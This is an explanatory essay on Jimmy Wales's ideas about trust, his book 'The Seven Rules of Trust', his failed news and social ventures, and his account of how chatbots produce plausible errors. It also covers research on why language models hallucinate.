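# Jimmy Wales on AI, Misinformation and Trust

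## How trust is built, according to The Seven Rules of Trust

Jimmy Wales, an American entrepreneur, co-founded the free online encyclopedia Wikipedia in 2001. He had previously studied finance at doctoral level and worked as an options trader. His first encyclopedia, Nupedia, recruited academics and put articles through seven stages of approval, which Wikipedia dropped. Wales traces part of the idea for Wikipedia to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek on how prices spread information without a central planner. He said on *Trust at Scale*, a podcast from the Canadian bank RBC, that he wanted the people working on an article to make decisions about it, rather than an editor-in-chief. In October 2025 he published *The Seven Rules of Trust*, written with the Canadian author Dan Gardner. In the book and in later interviews, he argues that people trust information when they can see who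 stands behind it, what it is based on and how its makers fix mistakes. His doubts about generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in training data) stem from that view.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, usually without giving a real name. Every article has a public edit history that records each change and the account or IP address that made it, and a talk page where editors argue over the content. Undoing a bad edit takes one click, and the community can block people who keep misbehaving. The two most important content rules are verifiability, which means readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source, and neutral point of view, which means editors describe a serious dispute without taking sides. Wales told Thoma (2026), in *Jimmy Wales*, that the site has 60,000 to 80,000 regular editors worldwide, of whom about 5,000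 do most of the work. The site carries no advertising and relies on millions of donations averaging about $10. Wales prefers this to relying on a rich patron. He said on the RBC podcast that if Elon Musk had offered ten years ago to pay all the bills, Wikipedia would now be at the mercy of Musk's whims.

### The decline in trust

Wales wrote the book after years of watching the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey, record falling trust in institutions. Matt Lucky, who reviewed it for the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, quotes its main figures. In 2001, half of Americans trusted the federal government to do the right thing at least most of the time, but by 2023 only 16% did. Trust in the news media fell from 53% to 32% over the same years. Lucky contrasts this with a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 64% thought Wikipedia was always or almost always accurate.

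Other sources support the media figures. Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* gives the same 32% for 2023, and a Gallup memo quoted in Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* puts trust at 53% in 1997 and just above half until 2004. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, reports a small rise from the previous year's record low, and Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, puts it at 33% in September 2026, up from 28%. The Pew Research Center asks instead about trust in information from national news organizations and finds higher levels, with a rise from 56% to 62% in a year, according to Eddy (2026) in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*.

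The government figure is less reliable because 2001 was an unusual year. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a series compiled for Pew, reports that 31% trusted Washington in a January 2001 poll, 60% in a Gallup poll after the September 11 attacks, and 48% by December. So "half" reflects a surge in trust after the attacks. Measured from January, trust still roughly halved by 2023, but it had also been at 17% in June 1994, before social media existed. The big drop came earlier, from 77% in 1964 to about a quarter in 1980. Trust in government is low (17% in September 2025, the latest reading in the series), but the polls do not show a steady decline starting around the time Wikipedia launched.

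The Wikipedia and government numbers can't be compared directly either. YouGov asked whether a reference work is accurate, while the government polls measure whether people expect those in power to do the right thing. Someone can trust the national weather forecast and still think the government is corrupt.

### Trust as a judgement of reliability

Wales writes in the first chapter, part of which AbeBooks reproduces, that "trust really is practical." People trust someone to do a particular thing. You might trust a close friend with your house keys and your secrets but not let her fix your car. Wales says we decide whether to trust someone by judging three qualities, which Frances Frei, a professor at Harvard Business School, draws as a triangle of authenticity, empathy and logic. Authenticity means that what a person thinks, says and does are consistent. Empathy is concern for the other party,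 and logic is competence. Kent Grayson, who co-founded a research center on trust at Northwestern University, told Wales that all three amount to reliability, and Wales adopts that as his definition.

Wales opens with the case of his daughter Kira, who was born with a dangerous lung condition. A San Diego doctor, Graham Bernstein, was still testing a treatment he had invented for it, so nobody knew how well it worked or what the risks were. Her parents had never heard of Bernstein, but after meeting him they agreed to enter her in his randomized trial. With no record to go on, they relied on their judgment of him. Kira received the new treatment, and it worked. One good result cannot show whether her parents judged well, which is why doctors run trials.

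Most trust involves even less deliberation than that. Lucky recounts Wales's example of automatic elevators, which replaced those run by human operators. Passengers trusted them without inspecting the machinery because they saw other people riding safely. Similarly, the public trusts astrophysicists because other experts do. This shortcut is sensible as long as somebody has checked the elevator, but it fits poorly with the three questions, since a passenger who copies the crowd has not asked any of them.

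### The seven rules

The first rule is "Make it personal." Wales holds that trust is won and lost between people, even when the organization is huge. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he explained that an organization can apply this at scale by picturing the one person whose trust it wants, working out what would earn it, and designing the system around that case. The chapter's main example is Charles de Gaulle in October 1962. An American envoy brought him documents to make the case that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and de Gaulle told him to put them away because the president's word was good enough. The example is an odd one for a champion of citations, since de Gaulle showed his trust by declining to look at the evidence.

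The next rule, "be positive about people", rests on the claim that humans naturally tend to cooperate, so a designer who expects only trolls will build the wrong thing. Wales cites surveys, run in many countries since the 1950s, that ask whether most people can be trusted. In the passage on Goodreads' *The Seven Rules of Trust Quotes*, he notes that the answers correlate with crime rates and education levels. The correlation is real, but low crime could as easily be a cause of trust as a result of it. Wikipedia's version of the rule is "assume good faith", which means editors should treat each other as sincerely trying to help unless their conduct shows otherwise. An editor may privately suspect another of partisanship but is still expected to answer as if they meant well. Wales told McKinsey that the norm is "not a suicide pact", and editors who go on doing damage lose the right to edit.

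The rule "Create a clear purpose" gives a group a way to settle arguments. Its chapter is titled "Wikipedia Is an Encyclopedia!", and editors can use that sentence to ask whether a quarrel is improving an encyclopedia or is just two people sniping. Wales thinks the rule holds for even the dullest trade. He gave Thoma the example of a cardboard box maker that sets out to make the best possible boxes and so knows which opportunities to turn down.

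The fourth rule is "be trusting", which Wales calls a little counterintuitive because you get trust by giving it first. Years ago he wrote on his own Wikipedia user page that anyone could edit it, and added "I trust you." He says people tend to live up to that kind of openness, but stop bothering when they are met with suspicion. In RNZ's *'I was very nervous at first'*, he said he had at first assumed Wikipedia would have to "lock things down". The book's natural contrast is Nupedia, which had seven approval stages. On the podcast Awesome at Your Job, Wales repeated a joke someone had made to him that these were the "seven rules of mistrust".

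Civility keeps disagreements focused on the text rather than the people. Wikipedia banned personal attacks early on. Wales still wants editors to disagree, and he quotes research finding that politically diverse groups of editors wrote better articles than politically uniform ones, after longer and more constructive debates. This is some of the best evidence offered for any of the rules because it compares groups that differ in the relevant way, but it measures the quality of articles, not people's trust in them.

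Wales illustrates the rule "be independent" with Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*. Less than two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris or anyone else. In *The power of a neutral point of view*, an extract from the book, Wales (2025) agrees with the policy but faults the timing. He argues that it would have looked like independence if Bezos had announced it just after the previous election, before anyone knew the candidates, but that so close to the vote it looked like the opposite. In his view, an organization that takes sides outside its mission makes people suspect it has a second, hidden one. Wikipedia therefore states as fact that Ronald Reagan was the fortieth president, but on how good he was it presents twenty-five surveys of experts and leaves readers to decide. Wales allows exceptions. He thinks a university should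 stay out of arguments about foreign wars but should fight a bill that restricts free inquiry on campus. He also concedes that the line is hard to draw and that committed, neutral-minded editors still disagree over whether "far right" is a description or an insult.

The last rule is "be transparent", which Wales thinks is hardest when an organization has something to hide. He told Thoma that Airbnb was defensive at first after a crisis over a damaged home, but then took responsibility, admitted the mistake and made real changes. He thinks customers forgive an error much more readily than a denial. Wikipedia also acknowledges problems publicly, with banners that warn readers of a dispute over an article's neutrality. In *The Seven Rules of Trust sees Wikipedia as a blueprint*, Anna Gát takes these banners as evidence that the site is still correcting itself. Wales told McKinsey that an organization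 can also fail to be transparent by pointing a newcomer to 700 pages of published rules.

*The Seven Rules of Trust* presents building trust as good for business. It tells of Quaker merchants who prospered because everyone knew they would not cheat. On the RBC podcast, Wales said they were honest about their negotiating position "to a fault". He wants every organization, down to the corner store, to take what he calls a trust inventory and ask how each decision affects trust. According to Axios' *Wikipedia founder says trust is broken*, he also wants the United States to treat the loss of trust as a national emergency.

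### Charlatans and honest scientists

Lucky objects that people often give or withhold trust regardless of whether the rules are followed. People trust charlatans who deceive them, care nothing for them and cannot deliver. Climate scientists and epidemiologists can be honest, caring and competent and still be widely distrusted. Lucky's explanation builds on Wales's own example of the elevator passengers. If people mostly copy the trust of those around them, whom they trust depends largely on who those people are. Cult members trust a leader who breaks every rule and distrust outsiders who follow them all. Lucky thinks a country split into two camps works somewhat like that, and that an institution can follow the rules perfectly and still lose half its audience.

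Recent polling fits this well. In Bell's series, Republicans' trust in the federal government rose from 11% to 26% between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, while Democrats' trust fell from 35% to 9%. The national figure moved only five points. AP-NORC (2026) found the same reversal in trust in information from federal agencies. The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Republicans also account for the rebound in Gallup's figure for trust in the media. Their trust rose from 8% to 22% in a single year while Democrats' barely changed, and it is hard to believe that newsrooms became that much more transparent in that time.

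A defender of the book could argue that the agencies may really have changed with the administration, so each party was judging their reliability. But that change made the agencies look more reliable to one party and less reliable to the other, which is most of what Lucky is claiming. Frei's triangle can account for this, because one of its questions is whether the other side cares about *me*, and partisans will answer it differently. It can also account for charlatans, if their victims believe them to be honest, kind and able. On that reading, the triangle describes how trustworthy someone seems. The rules are advice on how to deserve trust, and a person can seem trustworthy without following them.

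Wales has answered parts of this. In the chapter on independence, as Lucky reports it, he blames some of the distrust of scientists on scientists, universities and corporations that took partisan positions outside their core missions. That may be right about a university's statement on a distant war, but it does not help a climatologist whose core findings are themselves the partisan issue. On charlatans, Wales told McKinsey that he is always disappointed to see clearly untrustworthy politicians "getting a pass from their own supporters", and that he would like people to judge leaders much more strictly. He acknowledges the problem here but only asks people to stop. He also argues that slanted journalism wins clicks in the short run and loses trust in the long run, but he does not say how long that takes.

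His best material on divided camps is about people who write Wikipedia together. He told Thoma about a young volunteer in Taiwan who grew up being taught that mainland Chinese were brainwashed. The volunteer got to know mainland editors through Wikipedia and still disagreed with them, but could now see where their views came from. Working together under shared rules may well have this effect, but most people who distrust an institution never work inside it.

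### One success, seven rules

In her December 2025 netwars review, *The Seven Rules of Trust*, the technology writer Wendy Grossman objects less to the theory than to the portrait of Wikipedia, which she calls rosy. Many of Wales's stories about the site fixing its flaws depend on one or two determined people, such as those who built up its coverage of female scientists. She doubts that he is in a position to see how often editors guarding a favorite article drive newcomers away, or how hard it has become to create a new page and keep it online. She also notes that he does not discuss editor turnover. Wales has conceded some of this in interviews, accepting that the rules can be arcane and that a newcomer to a controversial article may face hundreds of pages of old argument over one sentence. Neither of them gives figures on editor turnover.

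Her criticism matters for the larger claim because the rules are Wales's interpretation of why one project succeeded. The book does not compare Wikipedia with projects that were just as open, civil and transparent but failed. Nupedia is the closest to a controlled comparison, since it had the same founder and goal, and many of its academics became core contributors to early Wikipedia. But dropping the approval stages also made contributing faster and opened it to far more people, so trust was not the only thing that changed. Gát adds that Wikipedia has no advertising or investors and is maintained by a large number of volunteers, conditions she thinks other organizations basically cannot reproduce. Wales believes companies can copy parts of the model, and he likes how X lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. His own later news ventures, WikiTribune and its successors, are a more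 direct test of whether the method works elsewhere.

In The Week's *‘No amount of money can change our mission’* (2025), Wales gave a simpler explanation of why readers trust Wikipedia, attributing it to their long experience of using the site. He said people may not fully understand how it works, but they can see the results and click through to the sources. If so, the rules affect readers' trust mostly indirectly. Good faith and civility help editors cooperate, cooperation improves articles, and years of good articles make readers confident. Each step is plausible, and the research on politically mixed editors supports the second. But nobody has shown that adopting the seven rules increases public trust in an institution.

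### What the book says about AI

*The Seven Rules of Trust* appears to say very little about AI, judging by its contents and reception. None of the nine chapters listed on Open Library has AI in its title. Penguin Random House's description of the book does not mention AI, and neither do the published extracts on personal trust and on independence. Gát complains that Wales does not address a future in which AI does much of the work of creating and checking knowledge, or explain how Wikipedia can cope with the spread of AI content. She is objecting to a missing argument, so the book may still mention AI in passing.

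Wales makes his case against AI as a source in interviews, where he applies the seventh rule to it. When Thoma asked him about Musk's claim that machines can be more objective than human editors, Wales answered that outsiders do not know how such a system produces its text, what data its makers trained it on or what instructions they gave it, and that trust becomes extremely difficult without that knowledge.

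## WikiTribune, WT.Social and Trust Café

Years before *The Seven Rules of Trust*, Wales began trying to bring Wikipedia's methods to news and social media. In 2017 he launched WikiTribune, a news site that readers could help write. He followed it in 2019 with WT.Social, a social network where members could edit each other's posts, and in 2023 with Trust Café, where members vote on how trustworthy other members are. He kept all three separate from Wikipedia and free of advertising. He wanted them to be an alternative to fake news and clickbait, but none has found a large audience.

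### WikiTribune

Wales announced WikiTribune in April 2017 with his co-founder Orit Kopel, who ran the Jimmy Wales Foundation. ITPro's *Jimmy Wales launches Wikipedia-style news site to fight fake news* traces the project to his alarm at American politics. A friend had persuaded him to give Donald Trump 100 days before making up his mind, but that January he heard Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway use the phrase "alternative facts" in an interview. His remedy was transparency, which was already close to the book's last rule. In a February article for The Guardian, quoted in Nieman Lab's *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales launches Wikitribune* (2017), he called it the "kryptonite" of false information.

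He planned to hire ten journalists to write about world news and to have volunteers check their facts and wording. The journalists would show their sources and post full transcripts or recordings of interviews. Anyone could edit an article, but the edit would not appear until a WikiTribune journalist or another trusted person had approved it, according to a London School of Economics blog post. Editors also posted an agenda each morning and invited comments on it, according to Nieman Lab. The launch editor, Peter Bale, told a newsrewired conference (2017) that some of the most popular pieces were "curated journalism", which gathered the best reporting from other outlets on a complex subject.

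WikiTribune was free to read, and supporters gave about £10 a month. Gian Volpicelli reported in Wired in April 2019 that crowdfunding had raised more than £137,000 and that larger donors, including the Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, had added around £400,000. Mathew Ingram, writing for the Columbia Journalism Review (2018) in *Wikipedia’s co-founder wanted to let readers edit the news*, lists $500,000 from a Google fund for news and a $100,000 matching grant from the News Integrity Initiative in New York. These are probably largely the same money. By April 2018 WikiTribune was reporting losses of more than £110,000.

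In September 2017, before WikiTribune opened, its team published a sample article about a gathering to promote the United Nations' Global Goals. The Times reported that readers found the article full of factual errors, incomprehensible sentences and liberal bias, and that some cancelled their donations in protest. The site opened on October 30, and by Bale's count staff and volunteers published around 1,000 stories in the first six months.

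Volunteers did little of the work. In Nieman Lab's *Several people are typing* (2018), Laura Hazard Owen counted 144 changes to the site on one day in July 2018, 112 of them by staff. Staff also made 57 of the 61 changes that created or updated an article. The site was getting about 20,000 visits a week and gaining about 20 monthly supporters each month. Readers contributed when they knew about a subject. One explained the chemistry of the nerve agent novichok, and an article on sea level rise drew an unusually large number of contributors.

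Wales and Kopel blamed the design. Kopel told Owen that readers were reluctant to change a complete story with a journalist's byline, except to fix a typo or an obvious error. Wales said he had "built Nupedia again", with too much control from the top. At the end of May 2018 they replaced the polished front page with a plain list of stories, many visibly unfinished, with the most recently edited first. This gave readers more influence over what appeared there, but it was a poor way to rank news. Owen found an eight-month-old interview with Gloria Steinem in eighth place, and nothing on the page distinguished important stories from trivial ones.

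In October 2018 Wales let ordinary users publish without approval and laid off the whole editorial staff, 13 journalists according to Nieman Lab's *WikiTribune is handing the keys more completely to its users* (2018). He and Kopel wrote that the structure and design "didn't let the community genuinely flourish", and that any journalists they hired in future would work for the community. Charles Turner, one of the laid-off reporters, largely agreed. He had noticed that staff features were often the site's most read and least edited articles, and he thought volunteers were right to leave them alone because rewriting someone's carefully built story would be vandalism. Another former employee told Ingram that the site was "effectively dead" without journalists.

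Money was also a reason for the layoffs. Wales told Ingram that the site had spent most of what it had raised and that he was now paying for it himself. He had told the staff that costs were unsustainable (Tobitt, 2019, *Wikipedia’s Jimmy Wales plans to hire journalists for rebranded ‘news-focused social network’*). The layoffs tested his diagnosis, since they removed the people he thought were intimidating the volunteers. Two days after he announced the change, 26 people edited the site. In November he said that editing was up considerably but would not give figures, and a year later he replaced WikiTribune with WT.Social.

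### The forecasts and Wikinews

Many who commented on the plan in 2017 expected trouble. Ingram (2017) expressed doubts the day after the announcement, in *Why the Odds Are Stacked Against the Jimmy Wales Journalism Project*. Adrienne LaFrance argued in The Atlantic that ten journalists could not cover the world and that managing volunteers would take up their time. She had worked at a Hawaiian news site that grew out of a similar idea, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's "Wikipedia for the news". In a passage quoted in RealKM's *The Problem With WikiTribune*, she also warned that a full edit history can make it very slow for a reader to work out where a story came from. This is a good objection to treating transparency as just publishing more.

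Emily Bell, who directed a center for digital journalism at Columbia University, thought WikiTribune would duplicate work that good reporters were already doing. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes predicted that crowdfunding would not pay for journalists in the long run, and he was proved right within eighteen months. Zahera Harb, a journalism lecturer at City University of London, objected to the use of unpaid volunteers, which she thought was closest to "exploitation". Volunteers ended up doing little work for the site, so her objection was hardly tested.

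Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, was more hopeful. He expected WikiTribune to do better than Wikinews, the all-volunteer news site that the Wikimedia Foundation had run since 2004, mainly because full-time editors would direct each story while the crowd searched and checked. Wales later decided that this professional supervision was the design's main fault.

WikiTribune published more slowly than Wikinews and did not outlast it. The English Wikinews published its first 10,000 articles in under three years, or nearly 300 a month, while WikiTribune, with a paid staff, averaged about 170 a month in its first six months. These rates don't account for length or quality, and WikiTribune's reporters got a few exclusives. English Wikinews then slowed, adding only about 12,000 more articles in the next eighteen years, and the foundation made the whole project read-only on May 4, 2026.

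### WT.Social

Wales opened WT.Social, which had no newsroom, in October 2019. Members posted links and discussed them in "subwikis", sections devoted to a topic. They could edit almost all of each other's posts, for example to rewrite a misleading headline or delete an unsupported claim. The person who created a subwiki had the same powers over it as everyone else. Wales told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that each forum on Reddit is a "fiefdom" whose moderators can shut out dissenters, whereas nobody would own a subwiki and people who disagreed would have to compromise.

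Members chose which people and subwikis to follow, which gave them a feed similar to Facebook's or Twitter's. Wales relied on voluntary payments instead of advertising because he thought they would give him an incentive to make people feel the site was worth their time in the long run, rather than to keep them clicking. He had three developers and a community manager, and planned to hire a few journalists later to take assignments from the most active subwikis.

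Membership grew quickly at first, reaching a reported 400,000 on December 3, 2019, less than two months after launch. By November 2022 the site had 508,980 members, so growth had slowed to about 3,000 a month. Even the early figures are a poor guide to how many people used the site, because new arrivals joined a waiting list. They could skip it by paying or by sharing a link with friends, which encouraged them to recruit others before they had seen the site. Downes was number 195,812 in the queue when he paid $12 to get in. Tobitt reported that 200,000 people were still waiting in late November 2019 and a little over 70,000 had been let in.

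The available evidence suggests activity was low. In early 2021 Wales told Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, about a beekeeping group he liked, which had about a hundred members and attracted several posts before it died down. In the same conversation, published as Reimagining the Internet's *Jimmy Wales Tells Us the Story of Wikipedia*, he worried that people who liked the idea would visit the site, find it boring and not come back. He had already admitted to the Stanford magazine that the site did a poor job of showing people its best posts. By April 2023 members were discussing the site's "deafening" silence. Wales replied that activity was moving to new software, where he was answering every post himself.

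### Trust Café

That new software became Trust Café. Members write the posts, as they did on WT.Social, but votes on trustworthiness now help decide which posts get seen. In September 2023 Wales told the broadcaster LBC that he wanted to replace likes and shares with votes "by trustworthy members of our community". He called it a "small pilot project" and said he was not really trying to publicize it. The Media Leader's *Wikipedia co-founder announces Twitter rival 'pilot'* described the site as short of both users and features.

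Votes raise a member's trust level, and a higher level makes that member's posts more visible. This could help with a weakness of likes, which count the same whether they come from a careful reader or a troll. But Wales's description leaves out the details needed to judge whether the system works: how much more a trusted member's vote counts than a newcomer's, how the first trusted members earned their status, and what stops friends from voting each other up. Such a system could easily end up rewarding popularity among the earliest members.

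Payment makes the score harder to interpret. Barbara Krasnoff reported in The Verge in January 2025 that members could also raise their trust level by paying, and that most would need the $8-a-month subscription to get past the lowest tier, Bronze. A subscription may deter people from creating fake accounts, but it is weak evidence that someone is honest. Requiring it of most members who want to advance is also at odds with Wales's earlier hope that nobody would have to pay. The site was still running in late 2026, and WikiTribune's old address leads to it, but it is unclear how many people use it.

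### Why the sites stayed small

Wales's original explanation, that the journalists had too much control, fits what Owen saw on WikiTribune. But it cannot be the main reason, because Wikinews was run by volunteers and WT.Social never had a newsroom, and neither kept enough contributors. A shortage of money explains why the journalists had to go, but not why so few volunteers replaced them. Wikipedia also had almost no money in its early years. Wales said in *On Trust with Jimmy Wales*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Where Shall We Meet, that the dot-com crash had made it impossible to raise any, which forced him to hand moderation over to volunteers.

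The nature of news better explains why WikiTribune and Wikinews failed. Wales told Zuckerman that he noticed a slanted Wikinews story about Colin Powell's resignation as secretary of state but was too busy to fix it, and three days later it no longer mattered. Wikipedia's article on Powell will be there for decades, so an editor can fix it next week. Reporting also takes time and access that few amateurs have. On the 2026 podcast, Wales said that WikiTribune "also didn't work". He recalled seeing a truck that had fallen into a hole near his house. He took a photograph for Wikinews but never found the two hours it would have taken to call the owner and the city. He added that volunteers who have time to attend a council meeting about a new road may be activists or developers with a stake in the result.

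Yet Wikipedia itself covers breaking news well. In Nieman Lab's *Why Wikipedia beats Wikinews as a collaborative journalism project* (2010), Lih credited this to Wikipedia's formulaic style and continuous format. The Wikipedian's *Does WikiTribune Even Stand a Chance?* (2017) compared a Wikinews article with four sources to a Wikipedia article with 114. Wikipedia's method is very good at combining and correcting published reporting, but somebody else has to produce that reporting first. Its editors can work from home and start late because professional reporters have already done the interviews.

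A beekeeping group does not go out of date in three days, but WT.Social had a different problem. People join a social network largely because other people are already there, and Facebook had more than two billion users. Jen Grygiel, a communications professor at Syracuse University, told the Stanford magazine that WT.Social needed to offer something exclusive, because journalists and people who follow the news closely were already on Twitter. The rush of sign-ups shows that plenty of people wanted an alternative, but a nearly empty network gave them little reason to come back.

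Wikipedia also had a small community at first, but its editors could write useful articles alone, whereas members of a social network need other people to talk to. Wales now partly accepts this, saying on the 2026 podcast that Wikipedia's methods are much harder to apply to sites where people come to say whatever they like. He still wants social networks to give their users more control, but he praised X's system of user-written corrections as an example and did not mention Trust Café.

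These failures suggest that openness is not enough to attract an audience. Wales told Tobitt that some great stories on WikiTribune got very little traffic, and that he came to think the only way to reach more readers was to use clickbait headlines and algorithms that keep people on a site, which he was not willing to do. The failures do not refute the book's claim that openness earns trust, because few people read WikiTribune and nobody seems to have measured whether its transcripts made readers trust it more.

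## How generative AI produces misinformation, in Wales's account

Wales started WikiTribune to counter false stories that people wrote. Generative AI worries him because it gives false answers to people who ask honest questions, and because it makes deliberate fakes cheaper to make and more convincing. He has explained both concerns in interviews since October 2025, and has also described himself as a heavy user of the technology.

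### Plausible errors

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Wales told Thoma that these AI systems predict the next word by choosing what seems most likely given the words before it. The result usually reads well, but a likely sentence can still be false. A model trained on thousands of articles about Taylor Swift will probably describe her accurately. Asked about someone obscure, it may give an equally complete and confident answer but invent the missing details. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact.

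Wales thinks the main danger is that the errors are believable. A reader could easily miss a wrong name for one of Swift's relatives or an album that does not exist, but nobody would accept that she was the first person on Mars. On the RBC podcast, he attributed this to how the technology works. A system that picks likely words tends to make likely-sounding mistakes, so readers don't see the odd claims that usually warn them of a bad source.

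Rosenbaum reports in *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales isn’t worried about Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* that Wales's favorite test of a new chatbot is to ask who his wife is. She worked in British politics and is "not famous but known", and he says the answer is always "plausible but wrong". The question is a good test because he knows the answer and a model's training data probably contains little about her. But one question from one person, with no published record of the replies, cannot establish an error rate.

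### The German ISBN case

Wales's best example comes from the German Wikipedia, where a volunteer wrote a program to check ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and traced several bad ones to a single user. The ISBNs looked at first like typing errors, but the books did not exist. The user was new and had asked ChatGPT for references without realizing that it could make up books and their ISBNs. Wales told Thoma that the user apologized and was allowed to stay because the mistake was made in good faith, but would have been banned for continuing.

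Wales did not name the volunteer, but the story closely matches one Mathias Schindler told in *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2025. Schindler had set out to repair broken ISBNs and expected to find mostly typos. The last digit of an ISBN is a check digit. In the 13-digit version, the digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the sum must be a multiple of ten. Language models often got this wrong, so the tool accidentally detected AI text. If the last digits of invented ISBNs are effectively random, the check will catch nine out of ten of them. It cannot detect when a real ISBN is cited for a claim that the book does not support.

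Wales mentions only one editor who added AI text without declaring it, but Schindler contacted several, so the problem was probably less isolated than Wales suggests. In February 2026, German Wikipedia's editors voted 208 to 108 to completely ban text written or edited with language models, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026).

The newcomer was trying to follow Wikipedia's verifiability rule. A fake reference can do more harm than no reference, because it makes a claim look as if someone has checked it, but it is easy to expose once somebody looks for the book. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a subtler problem, in which the cited source is real and looks relevant but does not contain the information. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write for Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles through an AI detector, which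 flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's launch. Staff spent a month checking those by hand and found this problem in more than two-thirds of them.

### How small error rates add up

Wales told Thoma that AI's error rate is still too high for it to write finished articles. An article is much harder to get right than a single answer, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose an article makes 40 claims, each with the same independent chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1%, the probability of an article without errors is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If it is 15%, the probability is 0.85^40, or about 0.15%, and the average article contains six errors. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong. With the same error rate, clustering leaves more articles free of errors than the calculation implies, but the remaining articles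 contain more errors each.

Human editors make mistakes too. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung reviewed more than 1,000 German Wikipedia entries in 2025 and found errors or outdated information in 40% of them. If each article made 40 independent claims, about 1.3% of claims, or one in 80, would be wrong. This estimate is very rough, because articles vary in length and the newspaper counted outdated facts along with false ones, but it suggests that an AI could match Wikipedia's accuracy without being perfect.

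### Why obscure facts are harder

Two theoretical papers support Wales on obscure topics. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a model good at predicting text should hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work and considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Nobody can work these out from other facts, so a model that has not learned one can only guess.

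Their key quantity is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. It builds on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist sees many species only once, the forest probably holds many more that she has not seen. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, there are probably many others that don't appear in it.

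The theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. It implies that a base model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the singleton rate, apart from correction terms that are small for a well-calibrated model with plenty of data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which many pages repeat. Wales makes essentially the same point about Taylor Swift.

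The theory fits the German case less well. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent facts that usually appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. One possible explanation is that the newcomer asked for a book to support a particular sentence and no suitable book existed. In that case, more training data would not have helped, and the model should have replied that it had found nothing.

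Kalai and colleagues think developers discourage models from answering "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, the expected score from guessing is p − 3(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, which is positive only when p is above 75%.

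Wales told Thoma that a model invents things "because it wants to provide a complete and confident answer". Kalai and colleagues attribute these inventions largely to how developers score their models, which developers can change. Their explanation doesn't require a model to want anything.

### Measured error rates

They have already changed it to some extent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. It answered no more questions correctly, but gave about a third as many false answers.

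Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a ‘Cartoon Imitation’ of Wikipedia* supports Wales by citing a 79% hallucination rate from a 2025 OpenAI study. That rate matches an earlier result for o4-mini on the same test, without web search. It is a poor measure of how often current chatbots give misleading answers to ordinary questions.

Many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they find, which Wales's description of next-word prediction leaves out. A model that can search doesn't need to have learned an obscure fact in training, but it can still misreport what it finds. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which tested such systems on questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages.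 They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so they have a stake in the results, and companies have since released newer models. But the sourcing problems resemble those Wiki Education found.

Wales told AFP, in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026), that newer models hallucinate less, but that the problem is still "very, very bad". He gave no figure, and how bad it is depends a lot on the task. On the RBC podcast, he was content for people to use Google's AI for quick, low-risk facts such as Tom Cruise's age. His account best fits a model writing at length about an obscure subject from its training alone. It is out of date where it suggests that models always give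 an answer or can draw only on their training.

### False news sites

People can also use the same software to deceive on purpose. Wales discussed this in *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview with Renée DiResta, who studies online abuse. He recalled a fake story from before chatbots, headlined "Pope Endorses Trump", that spread on social media. He thinks it would not have fooled Wikipedia's editors, because they would have known that popes don't endorse candidates and that Francis was an unlikely Trump supporter. A few clicks would have shown them that the site had only four pages. At the time, a hoaxer could easily make a page or two but not a whole news site. Wales thinks AI can now generate the remaining pages and make the site look much more plausible.

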